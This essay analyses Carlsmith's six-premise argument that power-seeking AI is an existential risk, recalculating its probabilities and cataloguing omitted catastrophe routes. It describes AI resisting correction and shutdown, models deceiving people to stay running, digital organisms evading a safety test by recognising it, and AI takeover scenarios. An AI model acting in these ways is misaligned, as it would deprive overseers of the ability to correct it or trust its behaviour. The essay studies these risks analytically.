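# Routes to AI catastrophe that the six-premise power-seeking argument leaves out

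## The six premises and what their product measures

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or do comparable, permanent damage to humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. One alternative is to describe a path to catastrophe, divide it into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, took this approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He used six premises and arrived at a probability of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised. As Carlsmith points out, this estimate covers only the path his premises describe, so it leaves out other ways AI could ruin the future.

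The worry behind the premises is about agents, which pursue objectives using a model of the world. Power is useful for almost any objective, so an AI agent with a faulty objective would tend to have reason to acquire power and resist correction. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup. He grants that a faulty system that doesn't seek power could do a lot of harm. But the harm would be limited by the power the system already has, and the system wouldn't resist intervention, so he finds it much harder to see how the problem could reach an existential scale before people contained it. This is why the argument concerns power-seeking rather than AI failures in general.

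In plain words, the six premises are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (highly capable AI systems that plan and understand what power would do for them; the full definition follows below).
2. Given 1, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems.
3. Given 1 and 2, it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
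4. Given 1 to 3, some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Given 1 to 4, some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. Given 1 to 5, this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith writes the "given" clauses with a vertical bar, the usual notation for conditional probability, so "| (1)–(3)" after the fourth premise means "supposing that premises 1, 2 and 3 are true". The probability of premise 4 is therefore the probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, given that APS systems are feasible, the incentives are strong and the safe versions are much harder to build. Someone who considers premise 1 very unlikely can consistently give premise 4 a high probability.

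### The terms

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks where top performance brings real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It engages in agentic planning if it uses models of the world to plan how to reach its objectives and acts on those plans. It has strategic awareness if those models represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use the same models to plan.

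Carlsmith gives examples to clarify which systems qualify. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a planner, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A thermostat doesn't plan at all. Writing a business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because the model may not be choosing the plan to promote any objective. The category is still broad, since an APS system need not match humans at everything, and Carlsmith says that he erred on the side of including weaker systems. An APS system can also consist of many smaller parts, none of them an APS system by itself. His toy example is a replacement for a chief executive in which one module generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings and a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical.

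Misaligned behavior is unintended behavior that comes from problems with a system's objectives. If a trading system loses money because it misjudged a stock, its behavior is not misaligned, because the problem is its competence. If an AI system is meant to supply electricity to two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms, its behavior is misaligned and could cause deaths. This is not yet misaligned power-seeking, but it would become so if the system hacked into extra computing resources to do its job, or resisted human efforts to take the grid away from it. Carlsmith also counts a seizure of power as unintended when designers think it likely and don't want it, but deploy the system anyway. He concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled".

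A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if it does not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any of the inputs it will receive. Full PS-alignment requires the same on every input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. Practical PS-alignment depends partly on the system's surroundings, so a system could have it under close supervision and lack it elsewhere. Premise 3 is the claim that practically PS-aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use. It can fail because practically PS-aligned systems turn out to be fairly easy to build, or because testing exposes the misaligned ones and nobody wants to use them.

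Carlsmith uses "deployment" to mean moving a system from a development, laboratory or testing environment into a position of real-world influence. He also uses "incentives" in premise 2 more broadly than usual. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them, then there are incentives in his sense to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. So premise 2 can be true even if nobody wants planning and strategic awareness for their own sake.

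Premise 4 sets its threshold at a trillion dollars of damage, in 2021 dollars. On the figures Carlsmith collects, that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl (about $770 billion), and a small fraction of one estimate of the cost of Covid-19 in the United States ($16 trillion). The threshold applies to all the systems together, and premise 5 also concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so the argument doesn't require any single system to take over the world.

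Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A slightly looser definition is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would qualify, but so could a future in which people survive without any say in what happens. Premise 6 is separate from premise 5 because Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power over AI systems. He is concerned with disempowerment that such systems impose on people who have lost control of them.

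### The credences and the multiplication

The table below lists Carlsmith's 2021 credences (subjective probabilities). The last column, calculated from his numbers, gives the probability that all the premises up to and including that row are true.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
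| 3. Practical PS-alignment much harder | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%. The multiplication is valid even if the premises depend on each other, as long as each probability is conditional on all the premises before it. The probability that six claims are all true equals the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on.

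The two 40% figures, for premises 3 and 5, lower the product most. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult but is much less sure about practical PS-alignment; it seems plausible to him that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way". On premise 5, he sees a very big gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control, and thinks the world might respond effectively before the second follows from the first. He leaves a 35% chance that premise 4 is false, largely because of warning shots (smaller failures that alert people in time) and the strong incentives everyone has to avoid mistakes on that scale. He leaves a 20% chance that premise 2 is false, mainly because collections of specialized systems that do not add up to an APS system might handle most of the valuable work. He says he hasn't thought very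 much about premise 6.

None of these numbers is firm. With low-end and high-end inputs, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith reports that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations are salient to him. In an appendix to the report, he restates the argument in three premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. This version drops the requirement of strong incentives and the trillion-dollar step, so it should hold whenever the six premises hold, and perhaps in other scenarios too. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it comes out slightly lower. Carlsmith reasonably rounds both to 5%, but rounding can hide a difference between two versions of the argument.

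In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, so readers can't tell which of them changed. Raising premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 by a fifth each (to 78%, 48%, 78% and 48%) would be enough to lift the product to 10.7%. It is also unclear what the new figure covers. In the introduction Carlsmith applies it to scenarios in which all six premises are true, but in the closing section he applies it to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which is a larger set of scenarios.

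Carlsmith gave a vaguer estimate, his latest on the question, in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. This is consistent with his 2022 revision but estimates a different quantity, because it has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to scenarios that satisfy the six premises.

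### What the product leaves out

The product is the probability that all six premises are true together. If they are, an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI has occurred, because premise 6 says as much. But such a catastrophe can also occur when one or more of the premises are false. The total therefore has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, and not all six true)

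The six-premise argument estimates only the first term on the right. The second term cannot be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the total. If the total counts only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking, the second term can be called the narrow remainder. If it counts all catastrophes that AI causes, the second term is the broad remainder, which includes the narrow one and so is at least as large. The 5% is therefore a lower bound on both totals, but a looser one on the second. The product may still exceed the true risk, including the omitted scenarios, if the credences are wrong, for example if 40% is far too high for premise 3.

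Carlsmith says all of this briefly, and mostly in footnotes. He lists several known hazards of arguments with many steps, including that the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false, and he accepts that this applies to his own argument. Even for power-seeking AI before 2070, he writes, estimates based on his premises "are lower bounds". Footnote 176 gives three examples. Practically PS-misaligned APS systems might gain real-world influence through unintentional deployment, even if they were not superficially attractive to deploy. People might build and deploy such systems without any strong incentive, for instance out of scientific curiosity. And systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power in misaligned ways. The footnote ends with "and so on", so he evidently did not mean the list to be complete.

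After reaching 5%, Carlsmith says he would probably add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit the premises, which makes 6% or 7%. He calls the adjustment especially unprincipled and remarks that differences of this size are in the noise anyway. The adjustment is easy to miss because the preceding sentence describes the unadjusted product as the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI, without mentioning the premises. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post in which Carlsmith asked for feedback, noticed that he was treating the product and the probability of such a catastrophe as roughly equivalent.

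The extra point or two covers only the narrow remainder. In footnote 182, Carlsmith excludes scenarios that do not center on misaligned power-seeking, both those where AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways and those where misalignment leads to existential catastrophe without any power-seeking. He kept a similar boundary in his replies to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland's comments on the report. He wrote there that estimating the chance of a near-optimal future would be too broad a task, because it would include the misuse of aligned AI systems, mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, and existential risks unrelated to AI. Carlsmith excludes these scenarios to limit what he studies, without finding them improbable or estimating their probability.

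Carlsmith knew that these six premises miss things, but he gives two reasons for keeping them. They do a decent job of representing his own key uncertainties, in "chunks" that feel roughly right to him, and if he learned that one or more of them were false, he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century. The second reason matters more for the estimate, because it implies that the risk left over if a premise is false is small. This is quite convincing for premise 1, since the systems he fears most will not exist by 2070 if nobody can build APS systems by then. It is less convincing for premise 2, where his own example of scientific curiosity shows that a few determined builders might be enough even if most of the world had little reason to join them. The claim needs checking for each premise, by asking what could still go wrong if that premise were the first to fail.

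## How to find the routes the premises leave out

An omitted route is a way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe while at least one of the six premises is false. Anyone who wants to add to Carlsmith's three examples can check a scenario against each premise to see whether the 5% already includes it, because each premise is usually either true or false in a given future.

### The test

The first step is to describe the scenario, including how it ends. The description has to cover the whole world up to 2070, not only the system that does the damage, because the premises are about what anyone can build and what all the deployed systems do. It also helps to check that the ending meets the definition of existential catastrophe, because some sources use a different bar. The forum post *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* sets it at roughly a catastrophe that plausibly kills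 90% of people.

The second step is to go through the premises in order and stop at the first one that is false in the scenario. The order matters because Carlsmith's credences are conditional on the earlier premises, so his 40% for premise 3 doesn't apply if nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If all six premises are true, the product of the credences already includes the scenario.

If a premise fails but the catastrophe still comes from misaligned power-seeking, the scenario belongs to the narrow remainder. One such scenario is Carlsmith's example of people who build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, in which premise 2 fails.

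Other scenarios lie outside the argument's scope. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes one in which predictive models become steadily better at helping with science, their designers never find a reliable way to prevent misuse, and someone uses a model to carry out a catastrophic terrorist attack. A premise is false here too, since no AI system has taken power from humanity. But Carlsmith left out such catastrophes on purpose, so the scenario counts only towards the broad remainder. A catastrophe after 2070 counts towards neither remainder.

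Sometimes we can't tell which premise fails first because the scenario is incomplete. The terrorism scenario, for example, leaves open whether APS systems also exist. We can fix this by adding the missing detail, and by splitting the scenario in two if both versions are possible.

More detail about a scenario does not help to classify it when the definitions are unclear. The same post describes a "correlated failure", in which society relies on many AI models that work well under normal conditions. Then a war or pandemic pushes them all far outside those conditions at once, while the people who should be supervising them are distracted or incapacitated. The models keep working competently towards the wrong things, and may mislead people into thinking everything is fine. This is probably misaligned power-seeking if the models deceive people in order to avoid a shutdown. It is much less clear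 whether it counts if they do it only because training rewarded them for reassuring people, even though the deception also keeps them running.

In such cases the best one can do is choose one reading of "power-seeking" and use it throughout. A broad reading tends to put the scenario in the product, and a narrow one tends to put it in the remainder. The total stays the same as long as the credences and the sorting use the same reading. Taking Carlsmith's credences on one reading and listing omitted routes on another can count a scenario twice or not at all.

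### The probabilities of failing first

Once the unclear cases have a reading, every possible world up to 2070 has either one first failing premise or none. This gives seven groups of worlds, which do not overlap and leave nothing out. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the sum of its probabilities in the seven groups:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six true) + Σ P(premise k fails first) × P(catastrophe | premise k fails first)

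The sum runs over k = 1 to 6 and replaces the single remainder term in the earlier formula. The probability that premise k fails first is the product of Carlsmith's credences in the earlier premises, multiplied by one minus his credence in premise k. For premise 3 this is 0.65 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.312. The table shows the results for his 2021 credences.

| First failing premise | Calculation | Probability | The world in question |
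|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.65 | 35.0% | Nobody can feasibly build APS systems by 2070 |
| 2 | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13.0% | People could build them but have no strong incentives to |
| 3 | 0.52 × 0.60 | 31.2% | Practically PS-aligned systems are not much harder to build |
| 4 | 0.208 × 0.35 | 7.3% | They are much harder to build, but misaligned power-seeking does at most $1 trillion of damage |
| 5 | 0.1352 × 0.60 | 8.1% | The damage is greater, but this power-seeking doesn't permanently disempower nearly everyone |
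| 6 | 0.0541 × 0.05 | 0.3% | It does, but the result is not an existential catastrophe |
| None | 0.0541 × 0.95 | 5.1% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking |

The probabilities add up to 100%. The first six rows give the probabilities of kinds of worlds, not of catastrophe, and most of those worlds may turn out fine. To get a row's contribution to risk, we need to multiply it by the probability of catastrophe in that kind of world, which Carlsmith's credences don't include. That probability is at least as high for the broad remainder as for the narrow one.

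About two thirds of the probability is in the rows for premises 1 and 3, so small risks there add the most to the total. A 1% chance of catastrophe in the premise 3 worlds adds 0.31 percentage points. The premise 4 worlds would need a chance of about 4% to add as much. The extra "percentage point or two" that Carlsmith suggested for the narrow remainder amounts to an average chance of 1% or 2% across the first six rows.

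These two rows describe different futures. If premise 1 fails, people may still have powerful specialized AI, but no APS systems. If premise 3 fails, APS systems are feasible but less likely to take power for themselves. That offers little protection against a person who uses them to take power or kill a great many people.

The premise 6 row adds almost nothing on any view. It covers worlds where AI systems have permanently disempowered humanity but the future is not much worse as a result, so a catastrophe would have to come from something else.

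### One mechanism in several rows

The table sorts whole worlds, whereas most lists of AI risks sort mechanisms. An engineered pandemic shows the difference. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether more than one AI agent is involved. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional harms by humans using a single capable model, with a direct path from the model's abilities to the release of an agent and mass deaths. None of the seven dimensions concerns whether APS systems are feasible or hard to align. The same path can therefore appear in almost any row:

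- Premise 1 fails first if APS systems are never feasible and a terrorist group designs the pathogen with a specialized biology model. It can also fail because a pandemic in, say, 2035 ends AI development before APS systems become feasible.
- Premise 2 fails first if APS systems are feasible but specialized models do nearly all the useful work, and someone misuses one of those.
- Premise 3 fails first if practically PS-aligned systems are easy to build, and one of them designs the pathogen because its owner tells it to.
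- Premise 4 or 5 fails first if some AI systems do seek power in misaligned ways, people contain them, and a human attacker releases a pathogen anyway.
- No premise fails if misaligned APS systems release the pathogen themselves and permanently disempower the survivors. The product already includes this version.

The mechanisms on a list can also overlap. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research project AI Impacts, describes four kinds of disaster. In the most discussed one, AI agents with bad goals take control of the future. The other three are that AI empowers people with bad aims, that AI labor causes destruction nobody wanted, and that AI makes competition more destructive. New weapons fit all of the last three, since people could use them maliciously, set them off by accident, or feel forced to build them because a rival might.

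So we can't estimate the remainder by listing mechanisms and adding up their probabilities. Suppose someone assigns a 1% chance to an AI-enabled pandemic that amounts to an existential catastrophe, and thinks it equally likely in every row. About 0.05 percentage points of this fall in the bottom row, where the product already includes a catastrophe, so only 0.95 points are new. The correction is tiny here, but it is larger for mechanisms closely tied to misaligned power-seeking. If the pathogen's most likely creator is a misaligned APS system, most of the 1% may already be in the product's 5%.

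### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith's argument as its example of a conjunctive model, in which a disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. The disaster therefore can't be more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. With three independent conditions of 50% each, the probability of disaster is 12.5% in the conjunctive model and 87.5% in the disjunctive model.

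The example of a disjunctive model comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at over 90% within our lifetimes. In his view, a lot of things have to go right for humanity to survive:

- The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to make things good. Among other things, a leading organization needs enough time to build and align its system.
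- Researchers have to solve technical alignment, which means noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it.
- The organization that gets there first has to work well internally. Its managers need to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, under great social and time pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

Soares models survival as requiring several things to all go right, so that any one failure leads to ruin. Critics object that splitting an argument for catastrophe into many steps can make catastrophe look too unlikely, and adding conditions for survival can make survival look too unlikely in the same way. Soares accepts that the conditions are correlated, mostly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He also accepts that some conditions trade off against each other, since a good enough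 technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He concludes that his list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

In a comment on the post, titotal raised a further objection, that Soares treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity but doesn't list this as a premise. I think this is largely right about the model's structure. The disjunctive model contains a conjunction, because ruin requires both that something goes wrong and that the resulting AI wins. Carlsmith's premise 5, which he gives a credence of 40%, covers much of the second condition. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is so limited that early AGI systems should be able to win. That is an argument for assigning a high probability to the AI winning, and a reader can reject it without rejecting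 anything on Soares's list.

The 5% and 90% estimates cover different periods, but they differ mainly because Soares is far more pessimistic about the same kind of scenario. The gap between them therefore doesn't show how much risk the omitted routes add. Most of the failures on the list are ways for the six premises to come true. If managers mistake a fake alignment solution for a real one, deploy the system and lose control of it, the scenario probably satisfies every premise. Soares even leaves out misuse, because he is fairly optimistic about how people would behave if humanity cleared all the other hurdles.

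Real disasters can combine the two forms, as explained on the EA Forum page. One might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is true. The sum over first failing premises has this mixed form because it keeps Carlsmith's conjunction as one term and adds six alternatives. The alternatives can't overlap, so the sum doesn't require assuming independence.

### Testing an exhaustive taxonomy

The test can only sort scenarios that someone has already thought of, so finding them takes another method. One way to do this without relying on popular stories is to start from a classification meant to leave nothing out. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) builds one on the model of fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace all the ways a system could fail. If the answers at every branch are exhaustive, the endpoints cover every case.

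Critch and Russell's tree starts from harm to society caused by AI and divides it by accountability. In Type 1, no unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology. In Type 2, the creators expected no major impact; in Type 3, they expected an impact but no substantial risk; and in Type 4, they expected harm but didn't intend it. In the last two types, the creators intended harm, and they are either criminals or other non-state actors (Type 5) or states (Type 6). Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 are not exhaustive, since those types all assume a creator whose intentions we can describe.

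The table below applies the test to an example of each type from the paper. The third column gives the earliest premise that could be false while the story still happens.

| Type | Example | Earliest premise that could be false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse responsibility | Automated companies trade among themselves and use up resources that people need to live | 3 | Unclear |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet | 1 | Outside scope |
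| 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious and distrustful | 1 | Outside scope |
| 4. Willful indifference | A company's automated testing creates problems that only its products solve, and the company ignores warnings | 1 | Outside scope |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals convert delivery drones to carry explosives | 1 | Outside scope |
| 6. State weaponization | A state uses armed drones for mass killing | 1 | Outside scope |

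Only the Type 1 example clearly reaches existential scale as written. The tree covers any harm to society, so for the other types we have to imagine a far worse version. The test is still useful because the email assistant and the testing system do harm through faulty objectives, without needing to plan or understand power. Harms like these could happen even if nobody ever builds an APS system.

The Type 1 example is harder to place because its story fits two versions. The companies' systems run businesses and make plans, so premises 1 and 2 are probably true. Their objectives are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, learned by imitating human business leaders, and people eventually can't shut the systems down. If the systems actively resist correction because of these objectives, all six premises might hold, which would put the catastrophe in the product. If each system just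 does the business its owners wanted, premise 3 or 4 fails and the catastrophe comes from how the systems interact, so it belongs in the remainder.

Type 2 also includes an unclear case. Critch and Russell mention lab leaks. If an APS system leaks and goes on to take over, whether the premises cover that route depends on whether a leaked system counts as deployed.

No single one of the six types corresponds to Carlsmith's scenario. A takeover by a misaligned APS system is Type 3 if its developers thought it was safe, Type 4 if they knew the danger and went ahead, and Type 6 if they were a government building a weapon. The types therefore can't be divided into those the six premises cover and those they miss, because each type can contain both sorts of world.

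This is less of a defect than it sounds. Critch and Russell point out that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful, since one could divide harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. Sorting scenarios by the first premise that fails is also exhaustive by construction, but it doesn't suggest any scenarios. The accountability tree does, because it makes us consider harm that no single developer causes and harm that people intend, both of which are easy to overlook if we begin with one misaligned system. So it makes sense to use the tree to find candidate routes and the premises to sort them.

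### Checking against a catalogue of risks

A second check is to look at existing lists of risks. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from published frameworks into a database that they keep updating. Their March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They had enough information to classify 1,480 of these by who or what causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

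| Question | Share of classified risks |
|---|---|
| Cause | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" includes risks that come from humans and AI interacting, risks that occur both before and after deployment, and descriptions too vague to classify.

Carlsmith's scenario belongs among the risks that AI causes after deployment, which make up about 28% of the catalogue across all three categories of intent. It is hard to assign the scenario to one of those categories, because a takeover is intentional on the system's side and unintentional on the developer's. The largest combination, at 18%, is intentional harm by humans after deployment, roughly what people mean by misuse. The next largest, at 14%, is unintentional harm by AI after deployment. So most of the catalogue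 falls outside the part where the six premises apply, and even that part includes many failures that involve no power-seeking.

The timing figures are less useful here because Slattery and colleagues take deployment to mean use by end users, not only by developers, while Carlsmith takes it to mean being in a position of real-world influence. An AI system that runs a company's research but is never sold could be deployed in his sense but not in theirs. The 13% therefore doesn't measure how many listed risks fail premise 4 because the AI system isn't deployed.

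The counts can't be read as probabilities, because the catalogue ranges from plagiarism to pandemics and, as Slattery and colleagues state, doesn't capture likelihood or severity. The counts also depend on how finely each framework divides its risks, so one framework may add ten entries for privacy while another adds a single entry for human extinction. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 risk categories in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025 as the team added 31 frameworks, so the increase doesn't show that AI became twice as dangerous over that period.

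A low count can also just mean that few people have looked for the risk. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from many AI agents interacting, which were the hardest kind to place in the accountability tree. Slattery and colleagues suggest that these risks may need more attention in future frameworks as AI systems increasingly act on their own and interact with each other.

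## Harm from AI systems that are not planning agents

All six premises are about APS systems, so multiplying their probabilities leaves out any catastrophe that comes from another kind of AI system. Carlsmith expects other kinds to play a key role in the economy whether or not people build APS systems. These other systems could do great harm if one made a mistake in a critical role, or if many copies failed at once. A faulty objective can also cause harm without leading the system to seek power. A system might even seek power while lacking one of the three APS properties.

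None of these catastrophes satisfies premise 5, because no APS system disempowers humanity by seeking power. An earlier premise can also be false, depending on what else people have built by then. For each case, the table lists the earliest premise that could fail and the remainder the catastrophe would belong to.

| Mechanism | Earliest premise that could be false | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in a critical role | 1 | Broad only |
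| Many copies failing together | 1 | Broad only |
| Misaligned behavior without power-seeking | 1, or 3 if APS systems are in commercial use | Broad only |
| Power-seeking without one APS property | 1 | Narrow |

### Mistakes in a critical role

A nuclear early-warning system judges whether signals from satellites and radar show incoming missiles, which it can do without making plans. If it mistakes something harmless for an attack, that is a failure of accuracy rather than misalignment.

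In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, believed the warning was a computer error and did not report it to his superiors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear systems, cites this case and notes other false alarms during the Cold War. AI might raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. Even so, according to the paper, nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing humans from decisions about nuclear weapons.

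Keeping a human in the loop helps less if that person trusts the machine too readily. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this concern about crises, since an AI system may overlook things that people grasp intuitively. As an invented example, suppose an old system produced 100 false alarms and officers believed 5 of them, while a new system produces 10 over the same period and officers believe 8. The new system is more accurate, but it could make an accidental war more likely.

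*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some uses of automation may also shorten the time for verification and political judgment, and that escalation can begin without an AI system deciding to start a conflict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes banning AI systems from making launch decisions, even under human oversight. It also proposes banning or tightly limiting AI advice on nuclear strategy. A rule that only requires a human in the loop would still allow such advice.

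A false alarm could start a nuclear war even if no AI agent were involved. Whether the war would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild.

### Many copies failing together

Engineers often guard against mistakes by adding backups, which work best if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose ten systems each fail in 1% of crises. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a weakness that all ten share, they fail together in at least one crisis in a thousand, and adding more copies would not change that.

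Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and models from different companies may share some because their developers use similar data and methods. Carlsmith mentions only in passing that safety-relevant properties can correlate even when developers don't coordinate. In the correlated-failure scenario described earlier, a war or pandemic exposes such a weakness everywhere at once, when people most need the systems to work.

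Developers might not find an AI system's weaknesses before they cause harm. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument about "powerful black boxes". Developers make current AI systems by starting with random ones and repeatedly adjusting them towards the behavior they want, so they don't understand the mechanisms inside. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects, and if the systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic. AI Impacts also gives the objections that people have long used and improved biological products without fully understanding them, and that harm could become more frequent without becoming large enough to threaten humanity.

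The Irish potato famine bears on both objections. In the 1840s a single disease ruined Ireland's potatoes, many of which were genetically identical, and about a million people died. Farmers had grown the plant successfully for generations without knowing about this weakness. But the famine never came close to threatening humanity as a whole, so the objection about scale still stands. To pose such a threat, a correlated failure of AI systems would have to reach much further and cause irreversible damage.

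### Misaligned behavior without power-seeking

Carlsmith describes a faulty electricity system that cuts off one of two towns in certain storms but doesn't try to gain or keep power. He says that it poses no threat to the entire future, which is clearly right for two towns. For this kind of flaw to cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to exist in the systems that run electricity, water and food supplies across most of the world, and something would have to trigger it in all of them at about the same time. This would be a correlated failure caused by the systems' objectives.

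He admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behavior comes from a system's objectives or from some other fault. This hardly matters for sorting omitted routes as long as the system doesn't seek power, because both kinds of failure belong to the broad remainder.

An ordinary grid controller can go wrong in a world without APS systems, where premise 1 is false. Carlsmith also imagines an APS version, which plans strategically to send electricity only to town A but never considers plans for seeking power, or ranks them very low. If developers find it easy to build systems like this, premise 3 fails. He says this would be great news for existential safety, but he isn't confident it will happen. It would require what he calls "a delicate dance", in which the system keeps overlooking plans that it could recognize and that would serve its objectives.

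Premise 3 concerns only power-seeking, so it can fail even if many AI systems are misaligned in other ways. The 31.2% probability that premise 3 is the first to fail is therefore not the probability that alignment turns out to be easy.

### Power-seeking without one of the APS properties

Carlsmith describes two experiments in which systems that may not plan at all showed something like power-seeking. In one, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet the players learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning this involved.

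The other experiment used simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomized the test to make it harder to recognize. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some got through the test and went on replicating faster. Selection was enough to defeat a safety measure twice, although the organisms had no understanding of Ofria or his aims.

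Carlsmith also sketches an argument for power-seeking that does not rely on planning. If a system reliably produces an outcome across many complex situations, and this ability carries over to a new situation where power would help, we should expect the system to take power there. He finds this argument less convincing if developers have trained the system to produce the outcome without visible power-seeking.

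A system could instead fall outside the APS definition because it lacks advanced capability. A hacking program, for example, could copy itself onto millions of computers even if it were worse than the best human hackers. But the definition covers many of the more dangerous cases. A group of smaller systems can have advanced capability together, and a system counts as a planner if its behavior is close enough to planning to justify the same predictions, whatever happens inside it. The better a supposed non-planner becomes at keeping power in unfamiliar situations, the stronger the case for counting it as a planner. Fairly few kinds of system could therefore disempower humanity without being APS systems.

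### Services that together act like an agent

A collection of specialized systems is the hardest case to classify. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which advanced AI consists of many services that each do a limited task. A translation service, for example, turns one text into another and then stops. It can use a great deal of knowledge about the world without having any long-term goal. Other services develop new services. Together, the services could do whatever people want from a single general agent, without anyone having to build one.

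Carlsmith agrees that no part of such a collection need be an APS system, but he thinks the whole may still be one. In his example of an automated chief executive, the planning is deliberate because people have designed the modules to pursue the company's earnings together. He also thinks that modular systems might start to behave like agents through interactions nobody anticipated. In a 2025 essay on the conditions for power-seeking, he applies his analysis to the whole agent when it is made up of modules.

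Drexler objects to treating a set of AI systems as one agent by default. Some systems might compete for a task or criticize each other's proposals, and there is no standard way to combine their aims into a single goal. This is a good reason not to assume every collection is an agent, but some could still be. A company's departments compete for money, yet we can predict a lot of what the company does by treating it as pursuing profit.

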